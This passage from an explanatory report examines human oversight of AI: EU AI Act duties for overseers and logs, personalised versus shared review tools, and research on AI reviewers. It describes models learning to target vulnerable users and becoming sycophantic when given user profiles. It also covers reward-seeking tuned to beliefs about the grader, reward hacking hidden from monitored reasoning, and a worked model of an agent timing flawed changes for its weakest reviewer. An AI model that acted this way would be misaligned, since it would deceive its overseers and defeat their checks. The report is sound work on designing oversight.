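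A company can apply the reasonable-reader test before anyone uses the tool, and an outsider can apply it again years later, even if Ana has left or forgotten the case. An explanation can't pass the test merely by persuading one person. The test also takes less time than quizzing each reviewer on each change, which could take longer than the reviews.

A company can make the imagined reader more realistic by testing an explanation on a sample of trained reviewers. If 18 of 20 correctly predict when access ends, the estimated success rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. A test with 20 people is large enough to identify a very confusing explanation, but too small to show that a good one is adequate for dangerous changes.

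Fairness to the people affected also matters. Suppose that Ana and Ben instead check an AI's loan recommendations at a bank. When the AI wrongly recommends a rejection, Ana catches the mistake 80% of the time and Ben 60%. An applicant the AI has misjudged in this way then has a 20% chance of losing the loan if Ana reviews her file and a 40% chance if Ben does. She didn't choose her reviewer, so the bank would find it hard to justify the difference to her.

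Giving Ana and Ben the same screen may not solve this, because they may have been using the same one when they reached catch rates of 80% and 60%. If a display fitted to Ben raised his rate to 75%, applicants would be treated more equally with two different screens than with one. Personal acceptance tests are much harder to defend. If Ben demands three years of income records and Ana demands one, two applicants with identical papers can get different answers even when neither makes a mistake.

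### EU duties that concern the individual overseer

The EU's AI Act contains elements of both tests. Its oversight rules apply to *high-risk* systems, which include AI used for tasks such as hiring and credit scoring, or as a safety component in certain regulated products. These rules would cover the bank's loan system, but usually not a coding agent that speeds up a web service. The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it (here, the bank).

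Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system and its interface so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, it must enable the deployer's overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it and notice when something goes wrong
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
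- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

These duties concern actual people, so Ben himself has to be able to interpret the output, and a manual that is clear only to others isn't enough. But the provider has probably never met Ben. It has to give him the means to understand the output, but it doesn't have to prove that he understood it. A provider that tests its display on typical loan officers would probably do enough. Article 14 neither requires nor forbids a personalized tool.

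The duty about automation bias is mild because it concerns only awareness. A banner reminding Ben that people trust AI too much might keep him aware of the problem without helping him catch any errors.

The deployer's duties depend more on the individual overseer. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the bank must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. If Ben can't make sense of a display that suits most loan officers, the bank has to act, for example by training him, giving him a different display or choosing another overseer.

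Article 26 lets the bank organize this work as it chooses, but the bank must follow the provider's instructions and carry out the oversight measures the provider has specified. If the instructions require reviewers to look at the AI's uncertainty before they decide, Ana can't remove it from her screen just because she finds it distracting.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and weakened its more general duty about what staff know. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff were AI literate, but now they have to take measures that support AI literacy. The lawmakers wrote that a strict duty didn't suit every company and burdened small ones most. A bank could meet the new duty with a course that teaches Ben little, although it would still have to show that he is competent to oversee a high-risk system.

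Fitting a tool to Ben also means collecting data about him. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. A tool that tracks which errors each reviewer misses might fall into this category, especially if managers use the results in appraisals. The tool itself would then need oversight, and Article 26 would require the bank to inform its staff and their representatives before using it.

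### EU duties that are the same for everyone

The provider must also supply instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these to be complete, correct and comprehensible to deployers, meaning organizations rather than individual overseers. They must cover the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks, the oversight measures and whatever the deployer needs to interpret the output. They must also describe any changes to the system that the provider has planned. If a display that adapts to each reviewer is part of the system, its planned adaptations seem to belong in that description.

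The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically, so that others can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That is short compared with the seven years for financial auditors in the United States. In the coding example, the fired employee copied the files six months after Ana's review, so a company that kept its logs for only the minimum period might have deleted them by the time the auditor asked.

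Article 12 also requires little information about the overseer to be logged. The logs must identify the people who verified a result only when the system is used for *remote biometric identification*, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs typically record inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, but that many serious failures come from how people delegate and oversee work. It concludes that such logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI do high-risk work together.

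This is a good argument for better logs but a less convincing reading of the law. Ben's alert settings could count as relevant to identifying a risk. But since the lawmakers explicitly required logs to identify reviewers for one kind of system, they probably didn't mean to require this for every kind.

Remote biometric identification is also the only use for which the Act says how many reviewers are needed. Article 14 bars deployers from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The Act's preamble, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to work for the same organization and one of them to be the system's operator.

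The two-person rule doesn't specify what each reviewer should see. If two officers do separate checks but look at the same cropped photograph, both can miss a scar outside the frame that would have ruled the man out.

None of the duties in Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 applies yet. The *Digital Omnibus* postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers explained that the technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. If a system is already on the market by the relevant date, the Act will generally cover it only if its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A bank that adds personalized displays to an old system in 2028 might therefore bring it under the Act if regulators consider the change significant.

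### Explanations for the people affected

The rejected applicant has a right under the European Commission's *Article 86* to ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. She has this right only if the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way, and she considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Her view therefore helps determine whether she has the right, but the article doesn't make the quality of the explanation depend on whether she is satisfied with it.

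Personal settings could make this explanation harder to give. Suppose Ana sees the AI's recommendation before she reads an application, while Ben sees it only after recording his own opinion. The AI then plays a different role in their decisions, and applicants couldn't learn from a standard letter about "AI-assisted review" how it was used in their cases. To explain a decision accurately, the bank has to know which settings the reviewer used.

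The European consumer organization BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, the reasons that convinced Ana are of little use to the applicant unless they show her what she could dispute.

Article 86 may already apply. The *Digital Omnibus* postponed the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. Its starting date was August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. However, the right it grants depends on whether a system is high-risk, and the rules that classify systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. It is unclear whether an applicant could use the right before then.

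She may have a similar right under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025) summarizes a case in which the EU's highest court interpreted that law. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later gave the customer information that, according to an Austrian court, suggested her credit was very good.

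The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, clear enough for her to understand which of her data were used in the assessment and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be suitable. If Dun & Bradstreet thinks the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she can see.

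The ruling seems to require an individual explanation that meets a general standard of clarity. The explanation has to concern the customer's own data and result, but the Court did not require the firm to check what she had understood or to adapt the explanation to her reading habits. The Court also required the explanation to describe the procedure "actually applied", so even one that suited her well would fail if it didn't match what the system did.

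An explanation that meets this standard may not help an overseer much. Telling the applicant "You would have passed with €200 more in monthly income" gives her something to check or dispute. Ben also needs to know whether the AI read her income correctly and whether it makes the same mistake with other people. The Court's reasons for rejecting a description of every step don't apply to him, since he may need that description to do his job.

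The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but the bank may not be able to avoid it by having Ben approve each one. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. If Ben almost always follows the AI, his approval might make no legal difference.

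### The draft standards

Technical standards could turn the Act's general terms into specific checks. The European Commission says it reviews a finished European standard and, if the standard accurately reflects the law, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a system that follows the standard meets the matching legal requirements, unless they can show otherwise.

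The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. The German standards body published an English edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on August 7, 2026. Its contents list includes:

- awareness of automation bias, and testing for it
- support for interpreting outputs, and training material for the designated overseers
- reaction time, overload and conflict
- retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring
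- for remote biometric identification, the competence of reviewers and ways to keep them independent.

Testing for automation bias could go well beyond Article 14, which mentions only awareness of it. The headings don't specify whether a company would have to test each overseer, which would favor the individual approach, or only a sample of typical users, which would be closer to the reasonable-reader approach. The headings on reviewers' competence and independence are in the part on biometric identification, so those requirements may not apply to every overseer.

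BSI, the British standards body, describes its draft *AI trustworthiness framework* as primarily for organizations that put AI systems on the market or into service. That makes a test of typical users somewhat more likely, since a software maker can recruit a sample of loan officers but can't easily test Ben. A companion draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026 and may determine how much the logs must record about the overseer.

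The oversight standard is still a draft. According to DIN, the public comment period ended on October 7, 2026. Until the European standards bodies adopt a final text and the Official Journal lists it, following the draft gives a company no legal presumption that it complies with the law.

The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is also a draft. It offers organizations of every type guidance on controlling and monitoring AI systems. Voting on the draft opened on November 24, 2025 (stage 40.20, the latest on record), and the comment period ran until February 16, 2026. The standard would not create a legal presumption in the EU unless Europe adopted it as a harmonized standard and listed it.

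### Doubts about the human in the loop

British lawmakers are more critical of human oversight than the wording of Article 14 might suggest. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, warns that AI systems are opaque and that people often don't know when AI affects them. The committee found that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). It wants anyone reviewing an automated decision to be informed and independent enough to form an objective view rather than just follow the system's output.

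The demand for independence counts against some kinds of personalization. In the stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues, more people reconsidered their rankings when the AI framed its arguments around their values. A loan tool that explained every recommendation in terms of Ben's values might leave him better informed but less independent.

Crick, a government science adviser who writes here in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their judgment in the time they have. He also cites Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that require human oversight. Green argues that such policies often give people tasks that evidence suggests they can't do reliably, and that the policies may create false confidence in flawed systems. If Green is right, personalizing Ben's display could make the bank's process look more careful without making it safer.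 To find out, the bank would have to measure whether he catches more errors.

In the press release *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, calls for new legislation and a single AI regulator. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee's 20 recommendations also include a ban on emotion inference. The proposals are not law, but such a ban could, depending on its wording, rule out oversight tools that adapt to a reviewer's apparent mood.

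Some financial regulators have similar doubts about relying on a human in the loop. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important. These were opinions, not new rules. But the doubts are reasonable, given that Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

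An emphasis on overall accountability would change what the bank has to prove. Its managers couldn't defend a pattern of wrongful rejections by showing that Ben had approved each one. They would need to know how often their reviewers catch the AI's mistakes and whether applicants do worse with some reviewers than with others. The bank could still use personal tools, but it would have to measure results for each combination of reviewer and tool.

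### Who answers for a personal setting?

Suppose the loan tool normally warns reviewers when an applicant's stated income conflicts with her bank records. Ben's settings hide the warning whenever the AI is at least 90% confident. The AI misreads an applicant's income with 95% confidence and recommends rejecting her application. Ben sees no warning and approves the rejection.

The bank has to answer to the applicant because it made the decision. Article 86 entitles her to an explanation from the bank, as the deployer. Whether she can also get compensation, and from whom, depends on other laws. She shouldn't have to find out who configured Ben's screen before anyone will deal with her complaint.

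How much responsibility Ben, the bank and the tool's maker each bear depends largely on how the warnings came to be hidden. If Ben hid them after the bank told him not to, he bears some of the blame. But the bank gave him software that let him do it, and it may have given him so many applications that he couldn't get through them with the warnings on. An employer that doesn't provide the time or support for careful review can't fairly put all the blame on the reviewer.

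If the bank let its staff choose any setting and never checked their choices, the bank is mainly at fault. Article 26 will require it to follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. A reviewer given a menu of settings by an employer can reasonably assume that someone has decided they are all safe.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when nobody chose the setting. Perhaps Ben dismissed several warnings quickly, and the tool learned to show him fewer. He may not have noticed, and the bank may not have known that the tool could do this. The maker should bear much of the responsibility, because it designed the learning rule and was in the best position to test what the rule would hide. The Joint Committee supports a similar principle, that those best able to prevent harm should have the duty to do so.

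The AI Act doesn't specifically mention personal settings. According to *Deployer obligations*, a guide by the Austrian regulator RTR, providers are responsible for the basic oversight tools and deployers for assigning competent people to use them. This division becomes less clear if the tool keeps changing in response to the deployer's staff instead of staying the way the provider built it.

A deployer can also take on a provider's duties, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes. One way is to make a *substantial modification*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page defines as a change after the sale that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

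If the maker tested the tool with confidence thresholds from 90% to 99% and offered reviewers that range, Ben's choice of 90% would probably not be a substantial modification, and the maker would still be responsible for offering it. If the bank's own engineers wrote a script that hid every income warning, the bank might become responsible as a provider. Courts have not yet decided such a case.

In practice, developers may use contracts to shift liability to deployers. The Joint Committee warns that powerful developers have far too much freedom to do this, and that deployers often have fewer resources and are less able to identify risks. A developer could advertise a tool as fully customizable and then make its customers responsible for every setting. A small lender that signed such a contract would accept a risk it has no good way to assess. The committee's proposed due diligence duties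 for developers, which Rijo describes, would make it harder to pass on liability this way.

Whoever assigns the blame also has to find out whether the setting made a difference. Suppose that reviewers who see an income warning act on it 60% of the time, and that without one they never notice the mistake. If Ben is like the other reviewers, his setting raised the chance of the error getting through from 40% to 100%, so there is a 60% chance that the normal warning would have saved the applicant's loan. If he had already been ignoring nearly every warning, the setting probably changed little, and the bank should have acted on his record long before the tool adapted to it.

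## Which is easier for a capable system to exploit, personal tools or a shared one?

When the bank's AI misread an applicant's income with 95% confidence, Ben's settings happened to hide the warning at that level. A more capable system's behavior might come to vary with the settings of whoever is on duty, and its flawed recommendations could then reach Ben when he is least likely to notice the flaws. Here, a system *exploits* an oversight tool if it gets flawed work approved by behaving differently where the tool or its user is weak. The system doesn't have to plan this, because training that rewards approval can produce the same behavior.

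The argument that personal tools make exploitation easier has four premises:

- The system can tell who will review its work.
- Reviewers differ in what they let pass.
- The system gains from approval.
- Personal tools widen the differences between reviewers or reveal them to the system.

Most of this could also be true of a team that shares one tool. Ana, Ben and Chloe would still have different weaknesses, and the coding agent might learn them from past reviews. Personal tools increase the danger only if they widen or reveal those differences. A tool that gave each person extra help with the errors that person tends to make might shrink them.

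### A model that singled out vulnerable users

An early experiment produced this kind of targeting in simulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models to earn positive feedback from users. Other language models played the users and rated the replies, much as people click thumbs up or thumbs down. In one set of conversations, only a vulnerable minority of users rewarded harmful replies.

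The model learned to behave harmfully toward the vulnerable users and normally toward everyone else, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. It recognized them from background information included with each conversation. This information usually implied that they were easily led, but the model also learned to target them without such hints, so it could evidently learn from other cues that separated the two groups.

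Such narrow targeting is hard to detect. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored no differently on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than it had before training. Spot checks could also miss the problem. Even if the model misbehaved in every conversation with the vulnerable 2%, a random sample of 50 conversations would have a 36% chance of including none of those conversations. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the harmful behavior only a little. Using another model to filter the training data helped more, but in some settings it led to subtler harmful behavior.

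The researchers designed the simulated users so that harmful behavior would be rewarded, and they gave the model the information it needed to tell users apart. The experiment shows that training can produce targeting when both conditions hold, but not how often they hold in practice. It also shows that targeting doesn't require much capability. The model had only 8 billion parameters and didn't need a plan, and it learned to target users even though it had already gone through safety training.

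Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to target than users. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its work, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. Annotators who talk with the model are easier to target, because the conversation reveals information about them.

### Can the system tell who is reviewing?

Ana could be in either position. If the coding agent submits a change and whoever is free reviews it, the agent may know as little about her as it would about an annotator. If Ana questions the agent at length, or her tool sends it a profile of her, she is more like one of the simulated users.

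A system can also learn a lot about people without a stored profile. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks. Two models then inferred each student's political views from the conversations. GPT 4.1 Mini's inferences were somewhat accurate for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%. The models' explanations of political topics reflected a student's views more closely only when the model had inferred those views correctly.

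People probably reveal their politics in conversation more readily than their reviewing habits. But a coding agent may have better evidence of those habits, because a team's old changes, comments and approvals are often stored alongside its code.

A single message can change how a model behaves. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to make a model agree with a doubtful claim. When the message suggested that the user would not welcome disagreement, the models failed 34.2% of the time to challenge a claim that needed correcting, compared with 14.0% when the user seemed open to disagreement. If Ana sounds impatient when she asks the agent about a change, she may get a more agreeable answer even though the agent has no profile of her.

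A company can make reviewers harder to identify by hiding their names from the agent, but the agent may still recognize them by their writing or questions.

### Profiles make models more agreeable

Stored profiles seem to add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message for an invented person, and in one condition they put a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before it. Inappropriate agreement rose for all 14 models, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the increase depended on the profile matching the message.

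The effect was weaker when a long conversation came between the profile and the message, with a total increase of 2.42 to 3.53 points. Without any profile, a conversation that revealed a user's personality raised inappropriate agreement by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when it came from a different invented person. Some of the increase therefore doesn't come from knowing the user, and a long social conversation may by itself make models more agreeable.

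Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern with their real users. They asked five models for personal advice with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a short memory profile drawn from those conversations. For three of the models, the profile was associated with the largest increases in overly agreeable advice: 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that memory systems made five models more sycophantic than plain chat history did, and that much of the increase came from the step that extracts what to remember. A condensed record of Ana's preferences may therefore influence an agent more than the full history it came from.

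These studies measured agreement with what a user says or believes, which is different from exploiting her weaknesses as a reviewer. But the two can overlap when an explanation is a conversation. If Ana says she assumes a fired employee loses access immediately, an agent inclined to agree with her may not correct her, and she will approve the change based on a false belief.

The choice of model may also matter more than the choice of tool. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, the matched profile raised inappropriate agreement by 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. Jain and colleagues found that neither profiles nor conversations produced a significant change for GPT 5.1. A company could measure this effect in its own agent before deciding whether to give it profiles.

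### What does a system gain from approval?

Ana's approval changes the agent only if someone uses that approval for training. But an agent that learned to seek approval during training may keep seeking it afterward.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model saved during training. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to please its grader behaves identically to one that aims to do the job well, as long as the grader rewards good work. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each snapshot on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other set these preferences are reversed. Any difference in the copies' behavior then had to come from what they believed about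 the grader and the leadership.

In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A snapshot from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early snapshot did so 40% and 24% of the time. The gap grew from 16 to 78 points, so the model seems to have become much more sensitive over training to what it believed the grader rewarded.

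These snapshots had no safety training, so the model OpenAI released may have behaved better. The experiment also concerned beliefs about a grader in general and did not test whether models adapt to individual reviewers. But Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that checks a model in use as a kind of grader. A model that follows its beliefs about a grader this closely might also follow a profile of what Ana tends to approve.

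People don't always reward flattery with approval, though. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large datasets in which people chose between AI responses. In one, the preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. Much of the preference for agreement appeared in cases where agreeing was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

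The results also depended on who was judging and how. When a user made an invalid moral claim, visitors to an open website that compares chatbots favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while annotators in a project on diverse values slightly favored the less agreeable one. If Ana and her colleagues readily approve changes when the agent admits a serious drawback, training it on their approvals could make it more candid.

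### When the weakest reviewer matters

Overseers differ in what they let pass, but much of the difference may be day-to-day inconsistency, which a system can't anticipate. Learning someone's lasting weaknesses by trial and error would also be risky for the system. Even if Chloe missed 26% of flawed changes, she would catch the rest, and her team would soon notice. A system is more likely to learn during training how to get past a certain kind of reviewer than to learn Chloe's particular weaknesses while working with her.

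Suppose that with personal tools Ana misses 4% of flawed changes, Ben 6% and Chloe 26%, while with a shared tool each of them would miss 15%. If the flaws are ordinary mistakes and changes go to reviewers at random, the personal tools are better:

(4% + 6% + 26%) / 3 = 12%

But if the agent submits flawed changes only when Chloe is reviewing, 26% of them get through, and the shared tool is better.

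The agent doesn't have to recognize Chloe reliably for this to happen. Suppose it acts when it believes that she is the reviewer and is right a fraction *a* of the time, while Ana and Ben are equally likely the rest of the time. Ana and Ben miss 5% on average, so the share of flaws that get through is

26% × a + 5% × (1 − a)

This reaches 15% when *a* is about 0.48. An agent guessing at random would be right a third of the time, so even a modest clue about the reviewer's identity could cancel the advantage of personal tools.

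An agent that waits for Chloe also gives up its opportunities with the other two reviewers. Out of 300 opportunities, 100 with each reviewer, an agent that always submitted a flawed change would get 45 past the shared tool. With personal tools, an agent that submitted flawed changes only to Chloe would get 26 through. If the company just rejects bad changes and keeps using the agent, the selective agent does less damage. But if the company would stop using an agent after catching it once, or if one bad change could be a disaster, the chance of success on the first attempt matters more. That chance is 26% for the agent that waits for Chloe and 15% for the one facing the shared tool.

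The comparison also assumes that the shared tool suits every reviewer equally well and that personal tools widen the gaps between reviewers. The table shows what the miss rates might be if these assumptions are wrong.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal tools that widen the gaps | 4% | 6% | 26% | 12% |
| Shared tool that suits everyone equally | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
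| Shared tool that suits Chloe badly | 8% | 10% | 27% | 15% |
| Personal tools that narrow the gaps | 8% | 10% | 12% | 10% |

A shared tool that suits Chloe badly is worse than either set of personal tools, both on average and against an agent that waits for her.

Whether personal tools widen or narrow the gaps probably depends on what they are fitted to. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment with alien patients, the accuracy gap between careful participants and overreliers was 0.12 when everyone got advice first and 0.02 with fitted help, although part of the reduction came from careful participants doing slightly worse. Fitting tools to preference looks riskier, given the driving experiment.

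Fitting a tool to Chloe's errors requires a record of what she misses. That record helps protect her, but it would be just as useful to a system trying to get a flaw past her, so it matters a great deal whether the agent can read it.

### One weakness that works on everyone

A shared tool removes a system's incentive to wait for a particular reviewer's settings, but any weakness in the tool affects the whole team. If the shared display omits how long permissions last, none of the three reviewers will have a reason to suspect the omission.

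If only Chloe's display left this out, the team would probably find the problem quickly. If five such changes were assigned at random, the chance that all five would go to Chloe is 1 in 243. Ana or Ben would almost certainly see at least one, and either might ask why Chloe had approved another. This protects well against honest mistakes but not against an agent that submits such changes only to Chloe.

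Shared weaknesses matter even more when several people review the same change. If two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws and their misses are independent, both miss 4%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both reviewers always miss exactly the same flaws. With miss rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.5,

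both miss = 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12

So 12% of flaws get past both reviewers, three times as many as before. The second reviewer now catches only 40% of the flaws that the first one misses, compared with 80% if the misses were independent.

Gorbett and colleagues studied AI models, so a company can't use their figures to estimate how much a common screen would raise the correlation between two people's errors. Even with different screens, the correlation would not fall to zero, because some flaws are hard for everyone to spot.

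### AI reviewers make many of the same mistakes

There is much better evidence on shared errors among AI models used as reviewers, an increasingly common practice at companies. If every overseer's tool relies on the same model to flag problems, the tools may miss the same problems even if they look different. Using different models helps less than one might expect.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether claims were true and compared the models in pairs. In part of the study, they used *probes*, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one kind of probe, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 when both models came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs (8.9%) than for same-family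 pairs (9.8%). With another kind of probe, the share was slightly higher for different-family pairs (8.9%) than for same-family pairs (8.4%).

The formula helps explain this. If two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws, lowering the correlation between their misses from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of flaws that both miss from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each reviewer's miss rate to 15% lowers that share to 6.8%. A company that gives its reviewers different tools just for variety could therefore miss more flaws if some of those tools are less accurate.

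Adding more reviewers also has limits. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21. Together, the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for the effective number of judges gives the same result:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

By this formula, even a hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons between AI systems, one system looked significantly better only if the researchers ignored the judges' shared errors.

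The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after correcting for accuracy. Harder questions explained little of this trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that errors are more correlated among more accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. More accurate reviewers miss fewer flaws in total, so they could still be safer than weaker ones. But a second opinion from another strong model adds less than its accuracy suggests.

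Changing the type of AI reviewer may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a cheaper kind of AI judge that applies a scoring rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors. Possible causes include similar training, a reluctance to give top scores, and reading the rubric too literally. The data can't separate these causes, but the last would be a concern for any team with a shared rubric, because if the rubric leaves out a convention that experienced people take for granted, every judge that follows it literally will make the same error.

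Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one had to be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. In one analysis, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and this method could prove an error rate of at least 11%. The method can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

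### A fixed test can be learned

A shared acceptance test is also a single, stable target. If training rewards a system for passing the test, the system may learn the test's mistakes along with its purpose.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues demonstrated this with AI judges that scored a small model's responses during training. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write scoring rubrics for each. The instructions for writing them didn't mention flattery, but some rubrics rewarded it. The social harmony rubric favored responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." For each value, the researchers trained one copy of the small model with a rubric that emphasized it and another with a rubric that favored its opposite.

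After ten training steps, the copies trained to follow the values agreed inappropriately only 0.34 points more often than the others. After 1,000 steps, the gap was 2.95 points, and it was positive for all 20 values. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Twenty values chosen at random gave results in both directions. Still, the experiment shows that a system can gradually pick up the weaknesses of the rubric it is trained on.

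Google reported a more worrying result in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The company analyzed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. It was looking for reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts that score well without doing the task properly. During the run, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

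Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26% increase refers to the number of shortcuts. It would have mentioned about 89 of those 100 in its reasoning. By the end, it would have taken 126 and mentioned about 80. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have seen shortcuts fall by about 10% when they had risen by 26%.

In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about as frequent as before. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions in the other run, though two runs provide only limited support.

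Personalized formats would not have prevented this, because Ana's summary and Ben's full log both draw on the agent's own account. If the agent stops mentioning something, it disappears from both. Having different tools helps the team only if some of them use different evidence, such as the code itself or a record of what the agent did.

A team's own checklist is less exposed if nobody trains the agent on its results, but the agent may still be able to read it. Personal tests are also exposed if their results feed into training. Williams and colleagues simulated vulnerable users who had, in effect, their own acceptance test, and the model learned that test from 2% of the conversations.

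### One approval or three

Ana's company requires one approval for most changes and three for risky ones. For risky changes, the agent gains nothing by waiting for Chloe, because Ana and Ben must approve too. If the reviewers miss flaws independently, personal tools with miss rates of 4%, 6% and 26% let 0.06% of flawed changes through, while the shared tool, with a miss rate of 15% for everyone, lets 0.34% through.

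Correlated misses could make the difference much larger. With the personal tools, no more than 4% of flawed changes can get through, however much the misses overlap, because Ana catches the other 96%. With the shared tool, the limit is 15%. But these rates are averages over many kinds of flaws, so a system that mostly produced the kind Ana tends to miss could get more than 4% of them through.

With these numbers, personal tools are easier to exploit if one approval is enough and the system has some idea who is reviewing. The shared tool is easier to exploit if everyone has to approve. A lot depends on whether the company recognizes which changes are risky. The change that stores permissions for an hour looks like a routine speed improvement, so it could easily go to Chloe alone.

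## Which parts should be shared, and which may vary?

A company can fix the parts of the tool that determine what an approval means and let overseers adjust the rest. All overseers would use the same evidence, keep the same records, apply the same acceptance test and get the same minimum set of alerts. Each overseer could change the format, the order of the material and the amount of detail, and could add alerts.

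Every version also has to include a short list of core facts, such as who can see what after a change and for how long. Ana can still have her two-sentence summary, but it has to mention the hour.

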